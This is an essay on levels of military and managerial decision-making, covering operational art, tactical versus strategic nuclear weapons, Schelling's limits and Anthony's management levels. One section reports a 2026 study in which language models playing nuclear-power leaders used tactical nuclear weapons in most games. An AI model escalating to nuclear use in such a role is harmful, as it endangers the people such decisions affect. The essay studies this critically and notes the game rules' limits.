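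These are good reasons to have a headquarters in the middle, but they are weaker evidence for a third kind of activity alongside strategy and tactics, because an organisation may add a layer just because one person has too much to supervise. Jablonsky himself describes commanders as becoming "more operationally and less strategically oriented" the further they are from the national leadership, which suggests a gradual change.

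Edwards concludes that the operational level developed as a useful response to complex warfare, but that its legitimacy is "socially constructed" and depends on circumstances. She points out that NATO and Britain built different forms of operational headquarters to suit their geography and habits of command. Her conclusion is right about headquarters, which exist because governments set them up, but it leaves open whether choosing intermediate goals is a distinct activity. On that question Svechin's argument is stronger than Owen's, because a commander who chooses the river as his goal is neither conducting an engagement nor deciding what the war should achieve.

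Edwards also asks whether artificial intelligence could make the operational level obsolete by reducing the work of staffs and speeding up their decisions. AI might well eliminate some headquarters, but a person or a machine would still have to choose the river. With fewer people involved, it would be easier to hand that choice to AI along with the tactics.

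## The charge that operational art displaced strategy

The Soviet commander who chose the river did so within a campaign that his superiors had designed. In *Alien: How Operational Art Devoured Strategy*, Kelly and Brennan (2009) argue that English-speaking armies lost sight of this when they borrowed the idea of operational art. The two Australian defence experts, one of them a retired brigadier, say that generals then began to make decisions that belong to governments. If they are right, a level that armies added to connect strategy with tactics has taken over part of strategy, although nobody decided that it should.

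### Who designs the campaign

Kelly and Brennan start with the Soviet Union between the world wars. Supreme headquarters, working with the political leadership, defined the theatre, set the campaign's objectives and allocated the forces. Operational art arranged the battles and supplies within each operation, so they consider it much closer to tactics than to strategy. They say that the commander of a "front", or group of armies, decided which operations would achieve the campaign's objectives, but they also assign that choice to strategy. The Soviet division of labour may have been less clear than their argument requires.

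Their next premise is that the U.S. Army, in its 1982 manual, made the operational level responsible for campaigns. The manual used "campaign" for roughly what Soviet officers called an operation. Renaming the Soviet operation would not by itself have shifted any responsibility, but soldiers also used "campaign" for the larger plan that settles whom to fight, where and with what. An officer whose job was to plan campaigns could therefore claim responsibility for both.

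That leaves political leaders as "strategic sponsors", who set a war's objectives, pay for it and wait for victory. Kelly and Brennan think this can't work, because nobody can choose sensible aims without considering how to achieve them and what sacrifices that would require. The theatre commander can't do the whole job either, since he doesn't control the diplomats or the civilian agencies at home. Kelly and Brennan conclude that the United States and its allies therefore win battles without getting the political outcome they fought for.

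The claims about Soviet and American doctrine rest mostly on texts. Thomas Bruscino, who teaches at the U.S. Army War College, disputes Kelly and Brennan's reading of the American ones. In War Room's *The Leavenworth Heresy?*, he argues that operational art replaced what the Army had called the tactics of corps and field armies, and that few people, if any, wanted to use it to exclude politicians. But he agrees that the concept later became too broad. The American services' joint definition came to include developing "strategies, campaigns, and operations", which left little for strategy to cover.

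### Why the Army put campaigns there

Kelly and Brennan give two explanations, neither of which assumes that generals conspired. One is that in 1982 the Army was preparing mainly to defend Western Europe, and the NATO governments had already agreed on how far forward to fight, which forces each country would provide and where those forces would go. Nobody writing the manual had to ask who should design a campaign, because the only campaign that mattered was already planned. This could explain why the writers overlooked the question, but not why they answered it by giving campaigns to the operational level.

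The other explanation is that senior officers wanted a defined jurisdiction. Kelly and Brennan connect this with the Goldwater-Nichols Act, which strengthened the regional commanders and had them report through the Secretary of Defense to the President. These commanders needed a defined job, and planning campaigns gave them one. But the act became law in October 1986, after both the 1982 manual and the edition of May 1986, so it can't explain either. At most, it helps to explain why the idea lasted.

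In *Surrogate*, Jackson (2014) quotes a later account by Kelly that fits the dates. A member of the team that wrote the 1982 manual told Kelly that the final draft did not mention an operational level. The Army's schools then sent representatives to a meeting about the draft. The staff college at Fort Leavenworth had no subject of its own, because the War College taught strategy and the branch schools taught tactics, and the operational level gave it one.

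The only source for this story is one unnamed participant, and Luttwak had already put the concept into circulation in 1980. The story may still explain why the Army adopted the concept so readily. If so, the Army drew one of its boundaries partly to suit its schools, and a boundary drawn for that reason need not match a natural division in the work.

### The wars they cite

In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait with a deep encirclement that Kelly and Brennan regard as classic operational art. Its commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, then negotiated the ceasefire, apparently without guidance from his superiors. He agreed that Iraq could keep flying its helicopters, and Saddam Hussein's regime used them against the uprisings that followed. This improved the regime's chances of survival, even though the rule about helicopters seemed like a detail for the commander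 on the spot. Kelly and Brennan ask who was thinking about the war as a whole while Schwarzkopf concentrated on the operation.

Kelly and Brennan find the same fault in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The war required one campaign to remove Saddam Hussein and another to establish a new government, and they say doctrine left unclear who should have foreseen the second. They quote a 2004 assessment by Bathsheba Crocker, who found no plan for preventing looting, providing security or running the country. Crocker also complained that the State and Defense departments were fighting each other and that the National Security Council had failed to stop them. That complaint fits Kelly and Brennan's argument poorly, because a quarrel between departments in Washington is a failure of senior leadership and has little to do with an Army manual.

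Their contrasting case is the Falklands War of 1982, in which Britain recaptured the islands from Argentina. Margaret Thatcher's government sent a task force within three days of the invasion, against military advice. She personally approved the sinking of the Argentine cruiser *Belgrano*. After Argentine attacks had sunk several British ships, London ordered the land commander to attack Goose Green, although he argued that it was strategically irrelevant. The government wanted a visible victory before public support weakened.

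Goose Green was only a small battle by the scope criterion, but the order to fight it was strategic by Clausewitz's definition, because the government in London was using the battle to serve the object of the war. The commander may have been right that the settlement had little military value, but the government, unlike him, had to maintain public support for the war.

Kelly and Brennan find a similar case in the American Civil War. In 1864 Abraham Lincoln told General Ulysses Grant to keep his army between the Confederates and Washington. He also made Grant give supporting commands to Benjamin Butler, a prominent Democrat, and Franz Sigel, who was popular with German immigrants, and both men failed. Grant fought his way south at great cost and ended up roughly where he could have started had Lincoln left him alone. A staff officer judging by military merit would have rejected both appointments.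 But Lincoln faced an election that year, and the Union could recover from two bad generals more easily than from a president who might make peace with the South.

These cases are good evidence that politicians sometimes have reasons to decide small military matters, but much weaker evidence about the effects of doctrine. In 1982 Britain had a limited aim, a small force and a government whose reputation depended on the outcome, and any of these could explain why its ministers paid such close attention.

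### Could the failures have happened without the doctrine?

Kelly and Brennan's history gives several reasons to doubt that Schwarzkopf would have received better instructions in 1991 if the Army had never published its 1982 manual.

They quote a 1936 text from the Army's staff school, which held that politics and strategy are "radically and fundamentally things apart" and that neither side should interfere in the other's work. They also quote Townsend Hoopes, a Pentagon official during the Vietnam War, who thought that by October 1967 the United States was fighting three loosely related wars there: a conventional war, a pacification effort and an air war against the North. So American soldiers and politicians could already lose touch with each other before 1982.

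Germany is an even harder case for Kelly and Brennan. Supreme headquarters issued the campaign plan for the 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union under Hitler's signature, so campaign design stayed at the strategic level, as they recommend. German armies captured millions of soldiers and still lost. The Strategy Bridge's *The Importance of the Strategic Level* similarly finds that German leaders could not turn battlefield victories into strategic success. Kelly and Brennan accept that the operational art was good and blame the strategy. That is fair, but it means the same kind of failure occurred without the American error.

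The "surge" of 2007 is evidence against this charge. The doctrine was fully in force when President George W. Bush sent more troops to Iraq over the opposition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commander there. Kelly and Brennan praise this as a return to proper campaigning. It also suggests that a determined president could take back control of the campaign without any change to the doctrine.

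They also make a more modest version of the claim. They compare strategic failures to accidents, which usually have several causes, and point out that doctrine is a cause armies can control. This is reasonable, and bad doctrine may well have made failure more likely. But establishing this for 1991 would take evidence they don't offer, such as a record of an officer who didn't consult Washington because he thought the ceasefire terms were an operational matter, or of an official who refused to answer for that reason.

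### Other explanations for the gap

Jackson accepts that operational art took over campaign planning, but he thinks Kelly and Brennan have the cause wrong. Many Western politicians and generals believe that civilians should name a war's desired end state and then leave the fighting to professionals. Eliot Cohen calls this the "normal" theory of civil-military relations, and argues that it does not work and should not. Under this norm, a general who talks openly about strategy seems to be meddling in politics, but he can legitimately discuss the same subject if he calls it operational art. Jackson therefore describes operational art as a surrogate parent that kept campaign planning alive. His explanation fits the 1936 text much better than Kelly and Brennan's does, but he concedes part of their case when he says that the doctrine reinforces the gap between politicians and soldiers.

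Milevski's *Strategy and the Intervening Concept of Operational Art* (2015) traces the rise of operational art to nuclear weapons. After 1945, strategists concentrated on deterring wars, and "strategy" came to mean almost the same as policy. This left no concept for actual campaigns until operational art filled the gap in the 1980s. Milevski thinks the change of labels did harm. Strategy, as Clausewitz understood it, connected force with politics. Modern official strategy is often a process for allocating resources, so an officer who connects tactics to it may only be connecting battles to a budget, in which case neither he nor his superiors are connecting force with politics.

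Bruscino also thinks that strategy changed first, and the timing gives him some support. Between the world wars, the Army and Navy had divisions that wrote war plans with help from their war colleges. After 1945, planning for nuclear war gradually displaced these plans. By 2006 the term "war plans" appeared only in the glossaries of the two main joint manuals on operations and planning, and by 2011 it was gone. He blames the war colleges, including his own, for neglecting military strategy while they studied policy more broadly. The decline began decades before the 1982 manual, although operational art could still have hastened it.

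The British historian Hew Strachan comes closest to saying that weak direction was enough for operational art to displace strategy. According to Edwards, Strachan's article "Strategy or Alibi?" (2010) observes that operational planning has sometimes stood in for strategic direction when there was no clear strategy. Strachan's example is General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, whom President Obama dismissed in June 2010 after a magazine quoted him and his advisers disparaging senior officials. Strachan's 2014 chapter *Strategy and the Operational Level of War*, which shares its title with Jablonsky's article, attributes their scorn to frustration at the lack of clear political guidance. Strachan says McChrystal "just wanted a strategy", whereas General Douglas MacArthur had lost his command in Korea after calling for a different one.

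The charge is a little too strong. According to *The McChrystal Affair and U.S. Civil-Military Relations* (2010), from the American think tank FPRI, Obama announced a "comprehensive new strategy" in March 2009. He wanted to reverse the Taliban's gains and promote a more capable and accountable Afghan government, and the administration chose to protect the population instead of concentrating on counterterrorism. So McChrystal had an aim and a broad method. But if the politicians didn't say how capable the Afghan government had to become before American troops could leave, the planners had to assume an answer, and their assumption would determine the size and length of the war.

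### Removing the level or repairing it

Kelly and Brennan want campaigns to be designed in national capitals again. They argue that modern communications let leaders follow a distant war closely, as kings once did from the battlefield. They see the "strategic screwdriver" as a return to the proper work of strategy. Bengo and Shabtai (2015), in *The Post Operational Level Age*, go further and would remove the operational level. They worry that officers at that level, who are experts in neither strategy nor tactics, will mistranslate between the two.

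Griffin (2015), in *Operational Art and the Operational Level*, agrees that a small, short intervention may not need a formal operational level. But its commanders still need someone to consult when something goes wrong, and that person is unlikely to be the prime minister. The coalition in Iraq had more than 180,000 troops at its height, and somebody had to fit each country's contribution into a larger plan. Griffin thinks the real mistake was believing that the operational level is "a purely military space". Milevski quotes a practical objection from John Kiszely, a retired British general, that the link between strategy and tactics weakens if one body designs a campaign and another carries it out.

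Constant discussion between the levels also has a drawback. Edwards cites the American scholar Milan Vego, who observed in 2009 that operational headquarters plan badly when they keep redefining their problem. Vego was not answering Kelly and Brennan, but ministers who reopened the plan every week could harm planning in the same way. Griffin's remedy therefore seems better for large wars, provided that politicians take part. Kelly and Brennan say that political leaders are no longer students of war, so moving the work to the capital would not guarantee that anyone there did it well.

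### How a middle level can take over decisions

Whichever side is right about the causes, a military staff can make a strategic choice while working out how to obey an order. Suppose a government orders a commander to drive an invader out of a province. He could stop at the border, or pursue the invading army across it and destroy it. His staff studies both options for months and recommends destroying the army. The ministers receive a detailed plan, have nothing to compare it with, and approve it. They keep all their legal powers, but the staff has in effect chosen how strong the neighbouring country will be after the war.

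The staff makes one large and visible choice, whereas the purchasing software shifted its orders a little at a time. The ministers miss its importance because it reaches them as a way of carrying out a decision they have already made. If this happens repeatedly, they may stop employing people who could draw up an alternative, which would make them depend on the staff even more.

A middle level can also end up with such decisions because nobody above it wants them. From outside, this looks much like a staff crowding out ministers, since the staff decides in both cases, but the remedy is different. Cutting the staff's authority may return the decision to ministers who were crowded out, but if they never took an interest, it may mean that nobody decides. The 1991 ceasefire looks more like neglect, because Schwarzkopf had no guidance to override.

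The problem may now extend to peacetime. In *Operational Art Unbound*, Kamena, who teaches at the Air War College, notes that American doctrine treats years of activity before any war, such as arranging bases and training partners' forces, as part of a continuous campaign. He warns that officers planning such work could create commitments that elected leaders never chose. The joint definition of operational art he quotes, from July 2025, still includes developing campaigns but no longer includes developing "strategies", as the definition Bruscino quoted did. Kamena wants planners to stay explicitly subordinate to civilian direction. They already are on paper, so civilians would have to change the practice by examining plans before the bases and promises make them hard to alter.

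## Levels defined by effect: tactical nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed states apply the words "tactical" and "strategic" to weapons as well as to decisions. A tactical nuclear weapon, which officials now usually call "nonstrategic", is roughly one meant for use against forces on or near a battlefield. A strategic one threatens the enemy's cities, industry, leaders or long-range missiles. These weapons are a hard test for the effect criterion, which classifies a decision by its consequences, because an officer who fires one nuclear shell to hold a road junction might start an exchange that destroys both countries.

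### Four ways to define the weapon

The Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2022) starts from the Pentagon's dictionary, which defines a strategic mission as one that attacks the enemy's capacity and will to make war and aims at "a long-range rather than immediate effect". It defines the tactical use of nuclear weapons as use in support of "a military mission of limited scope". Both definitions classify missions, so to classify weapons, officials need something they can observe before the weapons are used.

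Range is an obvious but unreliable way to distinguish strategic nuclear weapons from tactical ones. During the Cold War, the two superpowers called a weapon strategic if it could reach one of their homelands from the other. But some early Soviet submarine missiles flew only about 500 miles and still counted as strategic, because the submarines patrolled close to the American coast. The United States classed its intermediate-range missiles in Europe as nonstrategic, although they could hit central targets in the Soviet Union. The test works even less well for countries that are close together. Russia's Iskander missile has a range of about 500 kilometres, enough to reach Warsaw from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. Analysts list it as nonstrategic, but a Polish government would almost certainly regard the loss of its capital as strategic.

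Yield, the energy of the explosion, does not separate tactical from strategic weapons either. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists the Oreshnik missile, with six warheads of 250 kilotons each, as nonstrategic, but lists the Bulava submarine missile, with warheads of 100 kilotons each, as strategic. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) The American B61-12 bomb has a variable yield, from about 0.3 to 50 kilotons. Both fighter aircraft and long-range B-2 bombers can carry it, and it replaced both tactical and strategic versions of the older bomb. If the dividing line fell within that range of yields, changing a setting would move the bomb from one category to the other.

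Classifying weapons by intended target is closer to what the dictionary means, but one target can fit both definitions. The dictionary lists transport systems and stockpiles as strategic targets, and "supporting installations or facilities" as tactical ones. A railway yard behind the front, for example, may handle both an army's shells and a country's coal. The same warhead could also change category when a planner assigned it a new target.

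The remaining definition relies on treaties rather than physical properties. A weapon is strategic if an arms control treaty such as New START covers it, and nonstrategic if none does. NDU Press (2025) calls this the only official distinction among nuclear weapons. It classifies every weapon clearly, but sometimes wrongly. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a whole class of missiles that Washington considered nonstrategic, yet the definition would count them as strategic because a treaty covered them. Limiting the definition to *strategic* arms treaties would exclude that treaty, but it would also make the definition circular.

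New START expired in February 2026, so a definition that counts only weapons limited by the treaty as strategic would now leave Russia and the United States with none. Analysts still sort weapons by the delivery systems the treaty covered: intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. These categories remain in use because both countries know them and have no better ones.

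### The arsenals after New START

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep the central limits for a year after the treaty expired. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a U.S. official rejected the offer after the expiry and called the treaty a "bad deal". In May 2026 Russia still said it intended to stay within the limits, but no treaty any longer required the two countries to exchange data.

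Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 4,400 warheads for its forces: 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, 810 strategic warheads in storage and 1,794 nonstrategic warheads. Their total rose from the previous year mainly because they revised their nonstrategic estimate after U.S. Strategic Command put the number at "up to 2,000" in March 2026. They have little confidence in the exact nonstrategic number because nearly every launcher for these weapons can also fire conventional warheads, so counting launchers would overstate it.

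The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile in 2025. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* reports that the American and Russian stockpiles stayed fairly stable that year. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that each country has around 1,770 deployed warheads, and that Russia has about ten times as many tactical weapons as the United States. The choice of definition matters politically because the two arsenals looked about equal under New START's counting rules, but those rules left out well over half of Russia's usable warheads, including all its nonstrategic ones.

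### Exercises with limited use

In June 1955, NATO got an early indication that even small nuclear weapons could have large effects. During Carte Blanche, an air exercise over Western Europe, its air forces simulated dropping 335 atomic bombs in less than a week, most of them on West German territory. The press reported an estimate of 1.7 million Germans dead and 3.5 million wounded, excluding deaths from fallout.

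The targets in Carte Blanche were largely military, such as airfields, so the strikes were tactical by target and mostly by range as well. For West Germany, the result would have been a national catastrophe. The casualty figures are rough and came out through newspapers, but the exercise is still strong evidence against inferring small effects from limited targets. That conclusion doesn't depend on escalation, and the exercise did not test whether the two sides would have stopped there.

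In Proud Prophet, an American war game of June 1983, officials and officers played both governments for about two weeks, using actual war plans. The defense secretary and the country's highest-ranking military officer took part, though the organisers concealed their involvement. Paul Bracken describes the result in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). The American side tried limited nuclear strikes, hoping that the Soviet side would see their restraint and stop. The Soviet team took the strikes as an attack on the nation and replied with a huge salvo. The Americans answered in kind, and the initial exchanges caused half a billion simulated deaths.

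The Defense Department has declassified a heavily redacted version of its report on the game. War Room discusses the objectives and the course of play using the released parts, but outsiders still can't check much of Bracken's account against the record, including what the Soviet team knew when it chose to retaliate. The account also describes a single game, in which Americans decided how Moscow would react.

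NATO's Able Archer exercise that November followed a similar course. According to the National Security Archive, a limited nuclear attack in the scenario failed to stop the enemy, so commanders requested wider use and carried it out. But the exercise was meant to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, so its scenario had to reach the point of release. The exercise is better evidence of what NATO's planners thought plausible than of how a real opponent would behave.

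Games do not always end this way. *Nuclear War Games* (2024), a blog post, describes 15 runs of a game about a war between the United States and China, 3 of which ended in general nuclear war. The designers wanted to find the conditions that make nuclear use more likely, so this rate is not a forecast. But the runs started from the same kind of war and ended very differently, which suggests that the players' choices strongly affected the outcome.

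### Whether any nuclear use is strategic

James Mattis, then U.S. secretary of defense, rejected the category of tactical nuclear weapons in testimony to Congress on 6 February 2018. The Congressional Research Service quotes him as saying, "Any nuclear weapon used any time is a strategic game changer." Four days earlier, his department had asked for two more low-yield options, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles and a new cruise missile, in a Nuclear Posture Review that used the phrase "non-strategic nuclear weapons" throughout.

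The review says that low-yield options would help preserve "credible deterrence against regional aggression". Its case depends on what Russia might believe. Suppose Russia, losing a regional war, fires one small nuclear weapon at a NATO airfield. If the United States could reply only with very large weapons, Russian leaders might expect it to back down, because using those weapons would invite the destruction of American cities. A small American weapon makes a reply easier to believe, and if Russian leaders expect one, they should not fire in the first place.

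This argument assumes that Russian leaders think along these lines, which some specialists in Russian doctrine dispute. It also assumes that Russia would recognise the American reply as small. That is doubtful for the new submarine warhead, which the Navy began to deploy in late 2019. The Congressional Research Service notes that the same submarines could carry missiles with low-yield warheads and missiles with larger ones. A Russian radar operator tracking an incoming missile can't tell which warhead it carries until it explodes.

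Mattis's claim and the review's are mostly about different things, so both can be true. Mattis was talking about effects when he said that any nuclear explosion in war would change the whole conflict. The review's claim is about intentions, that a government can choose to use a nuclear weapon for a limited purpose and may want the means to do it. A general might fire a one-kiloton weapon only to stop a tank column, and the war might still become a global one.

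A decision can also be strategic without having a strategic effect. A government that explodes a nuclear weapon over empty sea to frighten its enemy into negotiating may destroy nothing and change nobody's mind. Its decision was still strategic, because it was trying to end the war.

Nobody chose the refugees' deaths in Lebanon in 1996, so the shelling could be tactical and still have a strategic effect. It is harder to say the same of the general with the tank column, because he and everyone else in his headquarters know that nuclear use might transform the war. By firing, he accepts that risk for his whole country, whatever he wants to happen to the tanks. Mattis's claim is therefore more convincing as a claim about risk, which requires only that the effects could be strategic and that whoever fires knows this, than as a prediction. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so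 we have no record from which to say that the effects would always be strategic.

### Limits that both sides recognise

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining between enemies, offered a different reason to treat all nuclear weapons alike. Two countries may both want to keep a war limited, but they can't easily negotiate while fighting, so each has to guess where the other will stop. They are likely to settle on a limit that stands out, because each side can expect the other to notice it and to expect the same in return.

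Such limits tend to be simple and all-or-nothing. In the Second World War the main powers in Europe did not use poison gas on the battlefield. Schelling pointed out that "no gas" needs no explanation, while "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom. Rivers and borders work similarly. The Yalu, between Korea and China, was a natural place for American ground forces to stop, even though the land on the far bank is much the same.

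Schelling argued that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons is useful, whatever their physical differences, because people everywhere regard nuclear weapons as different and governments know this about each other. A ranking by destructive power would mix the two, since a very small nuclear bomb can be weaker than a very large load of conventional explosive.

Schelling did not think a line between small and large nuclear weapons would hold as well as the line between nuclear and conventional ones. Suppose one side decides to use nothing over five kilotons. The enemy has no reason to think of five rather than three or ten, and in the middle of a war it may be unable to measure the explosions accurately. If it estimates eight, it may conclude that there is no limit. Schelling thought restraint would still be possible after the first nuclear explosion, but that the next stopping place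 would be much harder to find.

Destructive power varies continuously, so, as in the heap paradox, there is no obvious point where tactical weapons end. People can still keep to a line if they can all identify where it falls and if violations are obvious. A nuclear explosion is very hard to hide, so a violation of the line between nuclear and conventional weapons would be easy to detect. But a limit that depends on expectations can weaken when those expectations do. Critics of low-yield weapons worry that a government that plans for small nuclear strikes may weaken this limit by leading others to think of such strikes as an extension of ordinary bombing.

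Schelling's view of limited nuclear use also undermines the label "tactical". In a 1961 paper on the Berlin crisis, he argued that if the United States fired a few nuclear weapons, destroying the targets would matter less than the message to the Soviet leaders. By the purpose criterion, such a strike is strategic even if the bomb is small.

### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives some evidence of what happens when players don't share the human expectation. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, each side announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the intention, without seeing the other side's choice. The 30 possible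 actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and a model chose it in only one of them. Payne concludes that the models' "firebreak", or recognised stopping place, lay between tactical use and general war, much higher than where people have kept it since 1945. He also says that all three models treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as qualitatively different. If both statements are right, the models distinguished conventional from nuclear weapons, as Schelling's line does, but still crossed that line.

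Using tactical nuclear weapons rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 18 percent of actions at the tactical threshold, compared with 25 percent of all nuclear-level actions, which include threats and alerts.

An action intended to be limited can have a strategic effect. In one game, GPT-5.2 was close to a deadline and facing defeat when it chose a campaign of several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". A rule that simulated accidents then turned the choice into full strategic nuclear war. A random number determined this escalation, so the game doesn't show how often accidents would cause it in a real crisis.

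The rules also limit what the 95 percent figure can tell us:

- The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. The rules therefore rewarded escalation directly.
- Accidents could only push an action upwards, and they happened in 86 percent of the games.
- Twelve games had deadlines, which made a losing side desperate. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in all its deadline games but in only 17 percent of the others.
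- Nobody ran the same games with human players, who might also have used nuclear weapons often when the rules rewarded it.

Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and he expected newer models to replace these three soon. His results are good evidence that these models, under these rules, did not treat first nuclear use as forbidden, but weak evidence that language models are more reckless than people.

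### What an effect criterion can do

Historians can judge a strike by its effect once a war is over, but a commander has to decide whether to ask permission before he knows the effect, and most of what he doesn't know concerns the enemy. A single strike on a warship might lead one government to agree to a ceasefire and another to retaliate massively. Two captains could give the same order for the same reason, yet under this criterion one order would be tactical and the other strategic because their opponents differed.

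Judging by *possible* effects is more practical. A government can reserve for itself every type of action that could plausibly transform a war. This is a sensible way to handle nuclear weapons, and it explains why a head of state may control the release of even the smallest one. Some of the reserved strikes might have turned out to be minor, but asking first usually does little harm compared with misjudging a strike's effects.

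The same method works less well for ordinary decisions. Almost any patrol could kill civilians and cause a political crisis, so a rule that reserved every action with a possible strategic effect would leave the corporal unable to act. The criterion doesn't specify how likely or how large an effect must be before it counts, so somebody has to decide. Nuclear weapons are an easy case because everyone can tell whether an action involves using one.

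The purchasing software had no such edge to detect. Its orders mattered because of how the second supplier responded, and a more patient supplier might have kept its production line open for years. To classify the orders by effect, the firm would have had to predict how that supplier would respond to all of them together.

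## Anthony's three levels of management, and strategies nobody planned

A firm that can't predict how its suppliers will react could instead sort decisions by the kind of managerial work they involve. Robert Anthony of Harvard Business School proposed an influential scheme for doing this. Anthony (1964), in *Framework for Analysis*, divided planning and control into three processes, and he developed the scheme in a book the following year:

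- Strategic planning is deciding on changes in the organisation's objectives, in the resources for reaching them, and in the policies that govern those resources.
- Management control is making sure that the organisation obtains resources and uses them well in pursuit of its objectives.
- Technical control is making sure that resources are used efficiently in activities where someone can roughly calculate the best relation between inputs and outputs. The 1965 book calls this operational control.

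When the bakery's owners decide to leave the supermarkets, they are doing strategic planning. Agreeing a yearly budget with each shop manager is management control, and working out how much flour to order is technical control, also called operational control. Despite its name, operational control has little to do with the operational level of war, which is the middle level there, while operational control is the lowest of Anthony's three.

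### How the levels differ

The main contrast is between choosing objectives and working within them. Managers who prepare next year's budget take the company's aims, factories and structure more or less as given, while strategic planners may change any of these. This contrast applies the purpose criterion to a business.

Management control and strategic planning also follow different timetables. In management control, head office sends out guidelines, managers send back estimates, and their superiors review and approve them, on roughly the same dates each year. Strategic planning is irregular because problems and ideas can arise at any time. If a rival chain comes up for sale in March, the bakery's owners can't wait for the autumn budget to decide whether to buy it.

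Strategic planners rely heavily on information from outside the company, such as market studies or the cost of building in a new town, while management control relies more on the company's own records. Figures collected for one purpose often need reworking for the other. A plant's operating costs may be good enough for judging its manager, but someone usually has to rearrange them before using them to decide whether to close the plant.

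Even a simple forecast can mean different things at the two levels. A budget is partly meant to motivate people, so a company may set a sales target that only an outstanding manager would reach. A strategic estimate, however, should be the most reasonable guess available. If the company used that sales target to decide how large a factory to build, it would probably build one that was too big.

Anthony's scheme fits badly with the criteria of scope and time. He says that a strategic plan usually concerns only one part of the company, while the management control system has to cover all of it so that managers can keep the parts in balance. He says that strategic planning tends to look further ahead, but he assigns the typical long-range plan to management control because it only sets out the consequences of strategic decisions already made. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg later made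 a similar point in *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part II*, arguing that companies should have called their strategic planning "strategic programming" because no formal technique can create a strategy.

### Keeping levels that have no sharp edges

Anthony concedes that his three processes have no "sharply defined boundaries." He still distinguishes them because people who design planning and control systems will make "expensive errors" if they treat the processes alike.

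Anthony gives the example of a company that may some day sell a plant. Somebody proposes that the plant's regular reports show its stock and equipment at current market value, so that the figures will be ready for a sale. Anthony thinks this is a mistake, because collecting the figures all the time costs too much and is likely to get in the way of running the plant. The company can commission a special study if it ever considers selling.

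This is a good reason to keep a blurred distinction, since a few doubtful cases don't make it any less harmful to use the wrong method on the clear ones. But it can't show that there are exactly three levels. Any division that helped managers choose better methods would pass the same test, and Anthony calls his classification tentative. He also gives no figures for the harm done by using the wrong method.

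Anthony answers the objection that his levels differ only in degree, but only for the boundary between management control and technical control. Some people had told him that he was merely separating easy control from difficult control. He replies that technical control follows rules that a computer could apply. If a company knows the demand for a part, the cost of storing it and the loss from running out, it can calculate how much to keep in stock, and reasonable people will accept the answer. But a company cannot calculate how much legal advice it needs, so managers who disagree about that have no objective way to settle it.

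The contrast between stock levels and legal advice is convincing, but it depends partly on which formulas people have discovered. Anthony notes that factories had begun to schedule production with linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources, where foremen had once relied on intuition. Companies were also starting to use models to plan salesmen's visits, and he expected this shift to continue. So a decision can move to his lowest level because of progress in mathematics, even if its purpose and consequences stay the same.

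### Structured decisions at every level

Gorry and Scott Morton's *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971) dealt with this problem by separating two questions that Anthony's definition of technical control had combined. It used Anthony's three levels to classify decisions by their purpose, and then asked how far anyone has a definite procedure for making them, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon.

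Simon divided decision-making into finding the problem, working out possible solutions and choosing one. Gorry and Scott Morton call a decision structured if there are rules for all three steps. In a simple stockroom, a low count reveals the problem, a formula gives the size of the order, and the computer places it. If only one or two steps lack rules, the decision is semi-structured. They found examples of structured and unstructured decisions at every level:

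| Level | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Reordering common parts | Scheduling varied jobs on a workshop's machines |
| Management control | Comparing certain costs with the budget | Preparing the budget |
| Strategic planning | Choosing where to build a factory | Buying another company |

Acquiring a major facility, such as a factory, is strategic planning by Anthony's 1964 definition. But if a model can find the cheapest site, the choice also comes close to his definition of technical control. The definition of operational control that Gorry and Scott Morton quote from his 1965 book avoids some of this overlap, because it is about making sure that people carry out specific tasks well and doesn't mention calculation.

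*An Experimental Validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton Framework* reports a laboratory test with MBA students. In the test, the characteristics of information varied between types of system in the direction the framework predicts, although how the experimenters presented the material affected how well the students could tell those characteristics apart. This gives the categories some support, but it is little evidence of whether managers' actual work divides along the same lines.

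Gorry and Scott Morton say that the line between structured and unstructured decisions "is moving down over time", which in their diagram means that more decisions are becoming structured. Reordering stock, for example, once took a well-paid middle manager with considerable skill, but by 1971 a formula did better on average for standard items.

Under the 1964 definition, the lowest level expands as software becomes able to calculate more of the decisions above it, and could eventually include much of strategic planning. If purpose defines the levels, they stay where they are and software does more of the work at each one. Defining them by purpose is more useful to someone who delegates. A company that hands over whatever software can calculate may give up the choice of factory sites while believing that it has kept strategy for itself. It would still decide what the model should minimise,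 but if it entered only building and transport costs, the model would not account for the risk of flooding.

The software that lost its firm a second supplier was keeping a factory stocked at the lowest cost, which is almost exactly what Anthony meant by technical control. Anthony warned that managers must watch for changes in the conditions a technique depends on. But the firm had never recorded the second supplier's survival as one of those conditions, so nobody knew to watch it.

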